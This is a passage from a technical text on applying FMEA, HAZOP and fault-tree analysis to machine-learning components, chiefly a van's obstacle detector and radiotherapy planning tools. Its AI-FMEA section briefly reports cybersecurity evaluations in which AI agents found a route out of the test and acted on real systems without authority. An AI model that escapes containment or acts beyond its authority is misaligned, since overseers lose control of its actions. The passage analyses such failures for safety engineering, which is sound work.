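The conclusion that existing failure analysis applies is less secure. Such analysis requires a way to tell which outputs are incorrect, but the same paper suggests that a task such as recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to specify fully. People can usually judge a single picture even if they cannot write down a general rule, so "missed pedestrian" remains a usable failure mode. An error rate also does not show whether the errors cluster on particular objects, as the van's misses cluster on deer.

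The argument also depends on where the model sits in the system. Some networks are end-to-end: they turn camera pixels directly into steering commands, without producing a list of detected objects in between. An analyst could still record "steers too far left" as a failure mode, but not "misses a deer", because the network doesn't output detections. Salay and colleagues advise against encouraging end-to-end designs for this kind of reason, since ISO 26262 assumes a stable hierarchy of components.

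The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Khlaaf's argument applies mainly to the causes and occurrence scores in an FMEA, while Salay and colleagues' argument applies mainly to the failure modes and their effects. Both are compatible with an FMEA that treats the model as one part within an analysis of the whole vehicle.

### Wrong outputs as failure modes

In that kind of FMEA, the van's obstacle detector is a single part. Its function is to report every obstacle ahead, with the right class and position, in time for the van to react. Five failure modes follow from this function.

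| Failure mode | Example | Possible effect | What could reveal it on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No report of a deer | The van does not brake | Radar detects something solid |
| False object | A shadow reported as a deer | Sudden braking; the car behind hits the van | Radar detects nothing there |
| Wrong class | A cyclist reported as a parked motorcycle | The van plans as if the cyclist will stay still | The object moves |
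| Wrong position | A deer placed 10 metres too far away | The van brakes too late | Radar gives a different distance |
| Late output | A report arrives after half a second | The van travels 10 metres at 20 m/s before it can react | The picture's time stamp |

The last column matters because the model's output often doesn't show that anything is wrong. If the model misses a deer, it produces the same report as it would for an empty road. Without a second source of information, such a failure should get a detection score near 10, for the same reason that the frozen camera picture did. A late output is much easier to catch because the computer can compare the time stamp with its own clock.

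Severity is harder to score because it depends on the scene. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that the same missed or false detection can be hazardous near the vehicle and harmless far away, so they analyse patterns of misperception instead of single errors. At the van's speed, for example, five missed pictures in a row leave enough room for ordinary braking if the deer was 60 metres away, but not if it was 45.

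An analyst can deal with this by adding the situation to each row, but the table grows quickly. Five failure modes, ten classes of object, four distance bands and six combinations of light and weather give 1,200 rows. The analyst can merge many of them, provided that the list of situations is adequate. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* identifies getting such a list as the main difficulty with FMEA for a driverless vehicle, because there is no obvious way to find a complete or even representative set of scenes. The list may well have the same gaps as the training data, since a team that forgot deer when it planned the training pictures could easily forget them again when it lists situations for its FMEA.

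Wrong classes can be analysed more systematically with classification FMEA (CFMEA), which Salay and colleagues introduced in 2019 to adapt the method to classification models. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) cites CFMEA and its driving case study. A model with eight classes can confuse them in 8 × 7 = 56 ways, and some matter far more than others. Reporting a bus as a lorry may change nothing about how the van drives, whereas reporting a child as a plastic bag could be fatal. An FMEA gives these errors separate severity scores, while a test score that counts each as one error hides the difference.

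The remedies in such a table also interact more than they do in hardware. Numbering the camera's frames made a frozen picture easier to detect and did not affect the other rows. The obstacle detector reports an object when its score exceeds a threshold, and lowering that threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would catch some of the deer it now misses. It would also make the detector report some shadows as deer, and the van would brake for them. Burton describes safety assurance for a trained model as an optimisation across properties that may conflict. An analyst who changes the threshold to improve the first row of the table has to rescore the second.

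### Guide words for perception

Five failure modes cover the obvious errors, but an analyst may overlook less obvious ones. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the guide words of HAZOP to systems that use machine learning to interpret camera images. Of the eleven standard guide words, they dropped "before" and "after" because they cared less about the order in which a system identifies objects than about which objects it identifies. They added "intermittent" based on experience of real malfunctions. The table's examples for "less", "reverse" and "early" are illustrative; the others come from their paper.

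| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses something relevant | Misses a pedestrian standing behind another at a crossing |
| More | Reports several things that are not relevant | Reports joins in a taxiway's concrete as painted lines |
| Less | Misses several relevant things | Reports one deer in a group of four |
| As well as | Reports something that is not there | Reports a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
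| Part of | Misses something that is there | Misses pedestrians partly hidden by trees |
| Other than | Gives the wrong class | Reports the moon as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Gives a value the wrong sign | Reports an approaching cyclist as moving away |
| Early | Identifies something sooner than safety requires | Slows for a deer that is still far from the road |
| Late | Identifies something too late for a safe response | Identifies a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact |
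| Intermittent | Finds and loses an object, or keeps changing its class | Repeatedly reclassifies the same pedestrian |

Some of these overlap, and Molloy and McDermid accept that experience might reduce several of them to false positives and false negatives. They keep "more" and "less" for now because a system can also miscount objects of the same class.

The last two examples come from the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg. At the van's speed of 20 m/s, a warning of 1.2 seconds leaves 24 metres, slightly less than it would need to stop even with hard braking. The repeated reclassification did harm because Uber's software discarded an object's earlier path whenever its class changed. At one point, it therefore predicted that Herzberg would move along the turning lanes when she was crossing the road. An analyst who looked only at the classifier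 could have recorded the changing labels as a nuisance, because their danger became apparent only in combination with the program that predicted movement. This is the kind of interaction that concerns Khlaaf, and an analyst can find it in an FMEA or HAZOP if they know how the next component uses the output.

Not every deviation is hazardous. Molloy and McDermid consider the imaginary truck in the clouds unlikely to cause harm, since it disappears as the car moves on. The missed pedestrians at the crossing were arguably safe too, because the system detected the person most exposed to the traffic. The moon mistaken for a traffic light is a more doubtful case, because a car that slows down for it could be hit from behind.

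Molloy and McDermid define a hazardous internal system state to separate the dangerous deviations from the rest. It is a significant difference between the real world and the system's model of it, such as a stretch of road modelled as clear when someone is standing there. This difference arises between the parts of the system that interpret the scene and the part that decides what to do. The deciding part has no other source to check the model against, so it can choose an unsafe action even if its program is correct.

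The analyst applies the guide words to one scenario at a time. Each scenario specifies the type of road, the expected weather, the intended sequence of events, and the hazards that an earlier analysis of the whole vehicle identified. A worksheet entry for the van could list automatic braking as the function, the deer's direction of movement as the parameter, and "reverse" as the guide word. The deviation is that the model reports the deer as leaving the road when it is entering it. The hazard is that the van does not brake, the situation is a country road at dusk, and the consequence is a collision. A possible cause is a lack of training videos showing deer at that angle, and a derived safety requirement might be that the van slow down for any large animal near the road, whatever its apparent direction.

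Molloy and McDermid chose this flow-based approach because perception processes information. They see more merit in STPA for analysing the whole vehicle. They warn of a combinatorial explosion. To manage it, they suggest that the analyst choose a suitably high level of detail and note when one guide word leads to the same result as another.

### AI-FMEA and agents

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) have since extended FMEA beyond perception in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Their "AI-FMEA" lists twelve failure modes, some of them specific to AI agents, which plan steps, use software tools and act on files, accounts or other systems. They sort failures into four levels. The first is the technical component, such as a model that gives a wrong prediction. The second is the agent's operating loop, in which it may choose the wrong tool or retry endlessly. The third is the agent's conduct, such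 as whether it stays within its authority. The fourth is the network of agents and the people and rules that govern it.

| Failure mode | Typical causes | Signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound reasoning | Invented premises, omitted constraints | Contradictions between repeated runs | Check the reasoning before the agent acts |
| Unsafe actions | Ambiguous instructions, excess permissions, a mistaken target | Attempts to run destructive commands | Minimal permissions, an independent check on actions, rollback |
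| Poisoned or outdated memory | Stored entries that never expire, unresolved conflicts | Reuse of stale entries | Filter new entries, let old ones expire |
| Information loss between agents | Repeated summaries | Critical facts missing after a handoff | Pass on source excerpts, reduce handoffs |
| Containment failure during an evaluation | Reduced safeguards, an unintended route out of the test | Traffic crossing the test boundary | A list of permitted destinations, automatic isolation |

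The first of these departs from the 2017 view that a failure is always an incorrect output. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it through invalid reasoning, because the same reasoning could lead to a wrong action next time. They also count an agent as successful when it notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the problem to a person. An analyst therefore has to examine the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer.

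The higher levels partly answer the objection about emergence. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. A table that lists only components could miss this, but a row for the handoff between retrieval and model could include it. They also analyse cybersecurity evaluations in which agents affected real systems outside the test. They say such an incident spans all four levels: the agent finds a route out, continues past the intended boundary, acts on systems without authority, and exposes weak oversight of the test. A fix at one level, such as closing the route, would leave the other three weaknesses in place.

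The table has no columns for effects, severity, occurrence or detection scores, so it is closer to a checklist than to a complete FMEA. The omission is understandable because the effect of an unsafe action depends on what the agent can access. For example, deleting a temporary file and deleting a hospital's patient records are the same failure mode but have very different effects. A team that uses the table has to add the effects for its own system.

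For risk, Pan and colleagues propose a simple measure:

risk ≈ P(violation) × average severity of a violation

They warn that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, which makes the average hard to estimate. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in one task out of 100, and 99% of these violations cost €10 to fix while 1% cost €100,000. The average violation then costs about €1,010, and the risk is about €10 per task. The €100,000 violations account for 99% of that risk but occur only once in 10,000 tasks, so a test of 1,000 tasks would probably contain none of them. Scoring the "unsafe actions" row by its typical case would give a severity close to 1, so the team should split the row by consequence before scoring it.

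Estimating how often a failure occurs also requires a record of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 disengagements, in which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements adjusted for mileage. An agent's usage could be measured in hours of work or number of tool calls, and without such a measure, a list of incidents is not enough to assign an occurrence score. The score also becomes outdated when the team changes the model, a prompt or a tool, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

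### What the effects reveal about the cause

Engineers can use an FMEA of a model's outputs to decide where to put protection around the model, even if they do not know why it errs. In the van, a row for missed objects leads them to add radar, or a second detector with a different model and different training data. Salay and colleagues suggest comparing two such detectors and treating disagreement as a sign of a possible failure. They also suggest limiting a model to a range of actions known to be safe, and using partial specifications to filter its outputs. For example, if the specification says that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, the system can reject any reported pedestrian above that height.

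Repairing the model depends on knowing the cause of the failure, which the row for a missed deer does little to identify. An analyst can use the cause column to list every data shortfall that might explain the miss, but cannot score how often each occurs from the output alone. Burton's version of the table adds columns for the underlying insufficiency and its causes. These show the team what to investigate, but the team still has to fill them in with evidence from the dataset and targeted tests. Torc instead uses a process FMEA, which starts with the steps that produce the data and the model.

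## Process FMEA: working upward from data collection and training

A trained network has no parts with functions of their own, but the work that produced it divides easily into steps. Somebody decided which pictures to request, camera crews drove the routes, labellers drew boxes around the animals, and engineers started the training run. In a process FMEA, steps like these are the items, and analysts work out how each could go wrong and spoil the product, which here is the model. Manufacturers use the same method for production-line steps such as tightening a bolt.

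Three of the four assumptions behind a parts FMEA then hold reasonably well. The steps are separate because people organised them that way, and each has a function that someone can state, such as "label every animal in the picture". Each can also go wrong in a modest number of ways. For example, labellers can miss an animal, misname it or draw its box in the wrong place. Engineers can estimate how often this happens because most steps leave files that people can open. If a second labeller checks 1,000 labels and finds 12 wrong, the error rate is about 1.2%. The fourth assumption, that a fault can be traced to its effect, is harder to meet because every trace has to pass through training.

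The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, issued in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), covers process FMEA in two short paragraphs. They suggest using it to find sources of bias and limitation in offline training, which finishes before the system goes into service. They mention classification FMEA as an additional method but give no list of steps, failure modes or scoring scales, a gap that Torc set out to fill.

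### The ML FMEA

Torc Robotics develops self-driving lorries. In April 2025, five of its staff and Bodo Seifert of the testing company TÜV Rheinland published the ML FMEA, a process FMEA with the steps, failure modes and remedies already filled in. It divides development into eleven steps, and the table gives one example from each.

| Step | What can go wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The requests leave out data the model needs | Define the problem clearly and match requests to it |
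| 2. Collect data | Too few scenarios, especially rare ones | Sample widely, including edge cases |
| 3. Ingest data | Lost messages leave gaps in the sensor record | Resend lost data; compare with other sensors |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data reaches training | Check structure and data types automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values adds bias | Use a standard cleaning procedure |
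| 6. Train model | The model memorises its examples | Train and test on several different splits of the data |
| 7. Tune model | The tuned model does not generalise | Evaluate it on a separate validation set |
| 8. Analyse model | A single metric hides a weakness | Use several metrics and study the errors |
| 9. Deploy model | Nobody can undo a bad release | Keep a known earlier version to return to |
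| 10. Validate model | The test data derives from the training data | Collect an independent test set |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance declines without anyone noticing | Monitor for changes in the data and set safety indicators |

Failures in the early steps lead most directly to data shortfalls. Torc counts a late data request as a failure because the season may change before anyone collects the data. A team that asks for deer pictures in autumn could get only pictures of deer in grey winter coats, although the van will also meet deer in reddish summer coats. The suggested remedy is to write constraints into the request, such as the season, region, time of day or amount of rain.

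Poor synchronisation between sensors is a common problem at the ingestion step. At 20 m/s the van travels a metre in 50 milliseconds, so the distance to a deer can change by a metre between a camera picture and a radar reading taken 50 milliseconds apart. If the team uses the radar to place the labels, every label is slightly wrong. Torc recommends accurate time stamps and comparison between sensors.

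Some of the remedies in the table fit their failures poorly. For incorrect scaling of the data, the recommended remedy is to automate the creation of new features, which does not obviously correct the scaling. For inadequate features, it is to document every transformation, which would help someone find the mistake later but would not improve the features. A team that uses the table should therefore check whether each remedy would prevent or reveal the failure listed beside it.

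The ML FMEA uses the same three scores and RPN as ordinary practice. Users must supply the scores and the effect on the vehicle, so the template is ready to use as a checklist but does not yet trace how a faulty step leads to an accident. It came without a worked example, which Torc planned to publish later. Torc also suggests returning to the table after a failure on the road to look for the step that may have allowed it.

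### Guide words for a dataset

A prefilled table can miss failures specific to one project. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests finding failure modes with a guide-word method such as HAZOP, and Torc's template has a column for guide words. At the preprocessing step, for example, "missing" corresponds to badly handled gaps in the data, "incorrect" to wrong scaling, and "too little" to inadequate features.

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues propose using the words "no", "less" and "wrong" to look for problems in datasets, such as missing night-time pedestrians. The table below applies each word to three aspects of the van's dataset. All entries except the missing pedestrians are illustrative.

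| Guide word | Conditions in the pictures | Labels | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No pedestrians at night | Some pictures never reached the labellers | No pictures from country roads |
| Less | 5,000 deer in sunshine, 20 in snow | Only the nearest deer in each group has a box | Too few deer to measure the miss rate |
| Wrong | The camera was mounted higher than on the van | Young deer labelled as dogs | Pictures from another country's roads |

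Each entry is only a possible problem. Pictures from a higher camera may do no harm if the model performs equally well from both heights, and a test can show whether it does.

Guide words describe departures from an intention, so the team has to write the intention down. It cannot apply "less" until it has decided how many deer pictures are enough. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues give an example requirement of at least 10,000 pictures, all fully labelled. A dataset of 11,000 pictures with labels on only 9,500 fails this requirement, which suggests that 1,500 pictures bypassed the labelling step.

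An object that the team never thought of is harder to find, as with the list of driving situations. Analysts have a better chance of finding it if they also apply the guide words to the list of objects. For example, combining "less" with "kinds of animal" prompts them to ask which animals are missing. The answer still depends on who takes part, and Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues list reliance on expert judgement and the labour required among HAZOP's limitations.

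### Scoring a missing condition

Suppose the van's team chooses "conditions missing from collected data" as a failure mode of the collection step. The scores here are illustrative.

| Controls | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers look through a sample of the pictures | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| The team adds a coverage check | 9 | 5 | 3 | 135 |

The severity is 9 because a missed deer or pedestrian could cause a fatal collision. Occurrence is 5 because, in the team's experience, data collections often have gaps, and detection is 7 because people easily overlook missing data.

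For the coverage check, the team tags each picture with the object, the light and the weather. Ten kinds of object, three levels of light and four kinds of weather make 120 combinations. A program counts the pictures in each and flags any combination with fewer than, say, 500. If it finds only 12 pictures of deer at dusk in rain, the team can send the camera crews out again or exclude those conditions from the van's operational design domain. The check changes only the detection score, because it does not make gaps less common in the first collection.

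A detection score of 3 is justified only for conditions on the list of tags. If the list has no tag for deer, the program reports full coverage of everything else and doesn't reveal the gap. The team should therefore split the row in two. Conditions that were requested but not collected can have a 3, while those nobody requested belong to the first step of the process, where their detection score should stay at 7 or higher.

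Whether 135 is low enough depends on the limits each team sets. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* classifies an RPN below 125 as low, one from 125 to 250 as medium and anything above 250 as high, based on the hospital team's own experience. Under those limits, the coverage check would move the row from "must reduce" to "should reduce".

### Published uses in radiotherapy and elsewhere

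Radiotherapy departments have published some of the most detailed process FMEAs of automated tools. Before treatment, someone must outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan (contouring) and then plan the beams. The Radiation Planning Assistant, developed at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, automates much of this work.

Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, analysed how an automated tool plans treatment for cervical cancer. Three medical physicists and a radiation oncologist divided the workflow into 30 steps, from the scan to the physician's approval. The physicists found 68 failure modes with 113 possible causes, and scored each cause separately. Six physicists from four centres in South Africa and Botswana checked that the workflow and failure modes matched their own practice.

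The team could estimate how often the software itself fails from data rather than opinion, because it had already tested the tool on about 500 scans. Two failures in 500 is 0.4%, which scores 6 on the team's occurrence scale. The team then assessed extra checks, including second algorithms that independently repeat a calculation. With these checks, the average RPN fell from 91 to 68, the highest fell from 504 to 315, and the number of causes with an RPN of 200 or more fell from 15 to 7.

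All of that improvement came from lower detection scores, which the team estimated. It judged each check to be very, moderately or somewhat effective, and assumed that 20%, 50% or 80% of the previously undetected failures, respectively, would still get through. The team did not measure how many failures the checks caught, so the lower RPNs are based on what it expected them to catch. The version of the tool in this analysis also contoured each new scan by matching it to a set of scans with existing outlines, rather than using a trained network.

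A later FMEA by Nealon and colleagues covered more of the tool and found 290 failure modes, 126 of them specific to automation. According to *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy*, the largest group concerned the steps where people edit, review and upload the contours.

In Nair, Court and colleagues' *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), staff used four language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both since superseded), to look for failure modes the earlier analyses had missed. The models produced 190 candidates. The staff removed 67 duplicates and 44 that were irrelevant or too vague, which left 79 new failure modes. These had an average RPN of 110 when the language models scored them and 36 when the experts did, mainly because the experts thought the failures less severe and easier to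 detect.

Only three of the 79 had an RPN above 125, and all three concerned people's responsibilities. The highest, at 360, was a user skipping a quality check because they believed the software had already done it. "AI output bias for specific ethnic groups" ranked fourth, with an RPN of 105 (severity 5, occurrence 7, detection 3). This bias could well start with a shortage of data. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that too little local training data can lead to contouring errors, but thought reviewers would generally notice them.

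These analyses mostly cover the use of a finished tool. Their severity scores are comparatively easy to assign because the process ends with a dose of radiation to a patient, and physicists know the effects of a misplaced beam. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* traces some failures further back, to the quality of the input scans and the outlines used as correct answers in training.

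*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) comes closer to a process FMEA of training. It applies both FMEA and STPA to the development of text-to-image models, and one of its three scopes is the processing that creates the training dataset. The analyses drew on interviews with experts on these models and workshops with artists. The lead author spent about 10 to 12 hours applying one method to one scope, which is little effort compared with training a large model.

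### What the multiplied scores mean

The scales behind the scores show how far an RPN can depart from the actual risk. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) describes scales for a clinical process that includes a trained model. The occurrence scale covers failure frequencies from below 0.01% to above 5%, a factor of at least 500. The detection scale covers the probability that a failure escapes notice, from below 10⁻⁴ to above 0.2, a factor of at least 2,000. From the bottom of both scales to the top, the product of the two probabilities therefore increases by a factor of at least a million, while the product of the two scores increases only from 1 to 100.

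If the points on both scales are evenly spaced in ratio, each extra point of occurrence doubles the frequency of a failure, and each extra point of detection multiplies its chance of escape by about 2.3. A failure with an occurrence score of 2 and a detection score of 8 would then have the same RPN as an equally severe failure with two scores of 4, since 2 × 8 = 4 × 4, but it would escape detection about seven times as often. Similarly, the coverage check in the van's row cut the RPN by a factor of 2.3, but lowering detection from 7 to 3 would cut the chance of escape by a factor of about 29. The ratio of two RPNs therefore has no physical meaning, and in close cases even their order can be wrong.

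The car industry introduced action priority as an alternative in 2019. It uses the same three scores, but a table converts them to a high, medium or low priority, giving the most weight to severity and the least to detection. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 failure modes in a radiotherapy workflow and disagreed most about detection, even after discussion.

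Two failures in choosing a planning template both had an RPN of 120, but the action priority table gave medium priority to choosing one with the wrong beam settings and low priority to choosing one meant for another type of treatment machine. When the physicists used scores that emphasised severity, action priority selected 7 failure modes for attention. The traditional approach, which takes the top quarter of RPNs plus anything with a severity of at least 8, selected those 7 and another 23.

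Rangel and colleagues found action priority simpler to apply and apparently less sensitive to differences in scoring, but their counts make the second finding doubtful. Action priority selected 8 failure modes using average scores and 38 using the highest score any physicist gave on each scale, while the traditional approach selected 24 and 30. The traditional count is steadier partly because that approach selects the top quarter, which is always about the same size. For a process FMEA of training data, action priority has the further drawback of relying most on severity, the score the team is least able to judge.

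Teams that have real frequencies can use them instead of the scales. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (Kim, Juneja and Viscariello, 2024) estimates occurrence and detection from a check that staff perform twice. The same idea could work for the van's labels. Suppose one reviewer finds 80 wrong labels among 10,000 and corrects them, and a second reviewer then finds 20 more. If both catch the same share of the errors present when they review, each misses 20/80, or 25%. The dataset then started with about 107 wrong labels, and about 7 remain. Because these rates are probabilities, they can be multiplied. 1.07% of labels were wrong and 6.25% of those escaped both reviews, which leaves 0.067% of all labels wrong. This estimate would be too low if both reviewers followed the same faulty instructions.

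### From a development fault to an accident

Counting wrong labels helps a team rate occurrence and detection but not severity. The van's row had a severity of 9 because the team assumed that the missing pictures would lead to a collision. If the missing pictures are of deer at dusk, they have no effect on a van that drives only by day, and the severity is 1. A slow van with radar might stop late but harmlessly, for a severity of 4. For a fast van without radar, the severity could be 10. With occurrence at 5 and detection at 7, the same dataset gives an RPN of 35, 140 or 350.

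Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, specialists from aviation, rail and car companies and French research institutes, tried to make this connection systematically in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). They set out to examine every engineering choice in a model's development, identify where faults could enter, find the consequences for the system's behaviour, and then choose measures to prevent, detect or mitigate them. They defined a fault as a human action or choice that could affect the safety of the whole system, because a trained model will sometimes be wrong for statistical reasons even if nobody makes a mistake.

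One example of a fault is starting training with every weight at zero. In the smallest network, output = v × max(0, w × x), if v and w are both zero, the output is zero, and a small change to either weight alone leaves it at zero. The training algorithm finds no direction that improves the result, so the network never learns. This fault is easy to trace because the training loss does not fall and nobody would install the model.

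Most faults are less obvious. An engineer might discard blurred pictures to clean up the dataset and accidentally remove most of the ones taken at dusk. Whether the van then misses deer depends on how many dusk pictures are left, what the model learned about deer from daytime pictures, and the random starting values of its weights. Delseny and colleagues found it "intractable in practice" to determine how a fault would affect system safety, because the training phase is too opaque and complex.

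An engineer can still test one suspected fault by training the model with and without the discarded pictures and comparing the results. Since training involves chance, each comparison needs several runs. Testing fifty possible faults with five runs each would take 250 runs, and testing every pair would take another 6,125. The engineer would then know how the model's errors changed, but would still have to work out which errors could cause an accident.

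Delseny and colleagues therefore stopped the trace earlier, at eight intermediate properties: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. The analyst asks how a choice affects one of these, such as robustness, which includes giving similar responses to similar inputs. This is easier to answer, and engineers can often do so with a test. But the group regards the properties as necessary, not sufficient, for certification, and a process FMEA that ends at "reduces robustness" still lacks a severity score based on harm.

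Later work has made the problem smaller in some systems. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, examined a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. Its output is a single number, which can go wrong in the same ways as an ordinary sensor reading, by being out of range, offset, stuck or oscillating. Poor training data can cause harm only by contributing to one of these errors, whose effects engineers can analyse. A simple monitor based on voltage and temperature can also block the model's output before the battery overheats. In the van, the output-level FMEA of the obstacle detector could provide a similar intermediate step between training data and harm. Linking a particular data shortfall to a particular wrong output still requires an experiment. Skoglund and colleagues propose disturbing the model's sensor inputs, but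 this tests its response to bad readings, not the effect of gaps in its training data.

For the dataset, a backward analysis like Burton's traces an error found in a test to its root cause in the requirements, the dataset or the model's design. The harm is easier to judge this way because the engineers already know what the model got wrong.

*Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* reports failures of this kind in rectal cancer treatment. A model trained only on CT scans mistook a pelvic floor muscle for diseased lymph nodes, which MRI scans could have helped it tell apart. Its contours were also worse when frail patients were scanned on their backs, because patients with this cancer usually lie face down. Before anyone used the model, a process FMEA could have listed "only one type of scan" and "unusual positions missing" as failure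 modes of data collection, though it could not have shown that the first would lead the model to mistake this muscle for cancer.

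## Fault trees: working downward from a hazard to a learned component

Researchers could trace the rectal cancer model's errors back to the training data only after the errors had occurred. A fault tree also works from effect to cause, but engineers can build one before the model makes any mistakes.

### From the brakes to the detector

For the van, the top event could be "the van does not brake for an obstacle in its lane". Either the brakes do not respond to a command or no command reaches them, so the tree begins with an OR gate. No command reaches them if the planning program is faulty or if it receives no report of an obstacle. The camera and the radar can each report one, so an AND gate joins their failures. In the camera's branch, the camera may have sent no usable picture, the tracking program may have dropped the object, or the detector may have missed it.

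An analyst can trace a brake failure down to valves and wiring, but can't break down "detector misses the object" in the same way, because the network's layers and weights have no separate functions that could fail. Analysts therefore usually treat the miss as a basic event and estimate its probability from tests.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima show how much exact reasoning is possible before that point. In their example, a car with automatic speed control approaches a stationary vehicle for 15 seconds, which they divide into 150 steps. Their top event is a pattern of errors, in which the car fails to brake when it should in at least 19 of the steps. With fewer than 19, no collision can result. They then work backward one component at a time and determine which inputs would make it produce that pattern. (Computer scientists call this the weakest precondition.)

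The planning program fails to brake in a step only if the tracker reports no vehicle, so a collision from this cause requires the tracker to lose the vehicle in at least 19 steps. The tracker keeps tracking an object through short gaps in detection, which makes up for some of the detector's misses and never adds any. The detector must therefore have missed the vehicle in at least 19 images, although 19 misses will not always cause a collision. By limiting the probability of 19 or more misses, engineers also limit the probability of a collision from this cause.

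Czarnecki and Kuwajima switch to testing for the detector. They consider it typically infeasible to work out which images would make a neural network miss a vehicle, because nobody can specify the network's behaviour or inspect its logic the way they can with the tracker. They use test data covering conditions such as fog and the vehicle's appearance to estimate how likely each error pattern is.

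### Cause trees for ISO 21448

Under the definitions in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a functional insufficiency and its triggering condition contribute to hazardous behaviour only together. This suggests adding a level to the cause tree below "detector misses the object", where an AND gate takes the triggering condition and the insufficiency as inputs.

One of ISO's examples is a car that steers itself on a motorway while the driver watches. Its sensing has a weakness that sends it off course under one triggering condition. The camera that monitors the driver's attention also has a weakness, which a second condition triggers. Harm requires both weaknesses, both conditions and an inattentive driver, so these five events form a single minimal cut set in a fault tree. The two weaknesses are present on every drive, while the other three events occur only on some drives.

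ISO also distinguishes single-point insufficiencies, which lead directly to hazardous behaviour once triggered, from multiple-point ones, which do so only in combination with insufficiencies in other elements. The van's weakness with deer is single-point if the van has only a camera, and multiple-point if a working radar can also make it brake. Even a single-point insufficiency belongs to a two-member cut set, because the triggering condition is the other member, so an analyst who looks for single points of failure only among one-member cut sets will miss it.

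The AND gate needs care with probabilities. An insufficiency does not occur at some rate, because it is in the model from the day the model goes into service. What varies is how often each condition occurs and how often the model fails under it:

P(miss) = Σ P(condition) × P(miss | condition)

Suppose 40% of the van's encounters with deer happen at dusk or at night, when the model misses 95% of them, and the rest happen by day, when it misses 20%. The overall probability of a miss is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. Dusk and night account for 76% of the misses, which a single basic event with a probability of 0.5 would not show.

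A fault tree can include only the triggering conditions that analysts have identified. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, points out that an automated vehicle's surroundings may contain triggering conditions that are not evident to an expert. New conditions can also emerge, but teams generally treat a safety analysis as a one-time product. In a case study of vehicle detection with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, Adee used statistical tests to search recorded data for missing conditions, and as a result added traffic density to a causal model based on expert knowledge.

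*Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) presents a fault tree for object detection failures that includes triggering conditions. Dai calculated that, when detection fails, the probability of adverse weather is about 46% and the probability that the object is partly hidden is about 59% (both can be present at once). Either probability could be high because the condition makes failure more likely or only because the condition is common. If 59% of all objects were partly hidden, including those the system detected, the second figure would not be evidence that partial hiding contributes to failures.

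### A missing alert near a No Entry sign

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works down one branch of a fault tree to arrive at a number of test images. The example system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches an area marked by a No Entry sign. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network looks for the sign in each image. If the network finds the sign in enough images, a fixed rule confirms it and a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The system can also brake, but Pai leaves that function out.

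Pilots should see the sign themselves, so the system is an additional safeguard. A malfunction of the alert therefore counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

Pai corrects an error in the fault tree that Dmitriev and colleagues published for the system in 2024. They treated a missing alert as equivalent to a loss of the alert function, but an alert can also be missing when all the equipment works, because the network did not recognise the sign. A simple self-test would detect failed equipment but not an unrecognised sign.

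In Pai's tree, the top event is a malfunction of the alert, either a false alert or a missing one. Its possible causes are random hardware failures, a malfunction of the cockpit warning and a malfunction of the controller, possibly because the network sent it a wrong report about the sign. Pai leaves out programming errors in the controller and the warning system, in line with aviation practice. Aviation engineers do not assign ordinary software a failure probability and rely on rigorous development to find and correct its errors. Pai departs from this practice for the network by treating its wrong reports as a basic event with a probability.

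Pai keeps the earlier tree's budget for this event, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the budget to get a working target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Pai uses this target as the limit for one approach to one sign in the rest of the calculation.

### From one alert to twelve images

The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, and detection starts 85 metres from the sign. At that speed, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection, during which the network processes twelve images.

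The rule confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve, in any order. The alert is missing if the network misses the sign in seven or more, so this is a K-of-M gate with K = 7 and M = 12.

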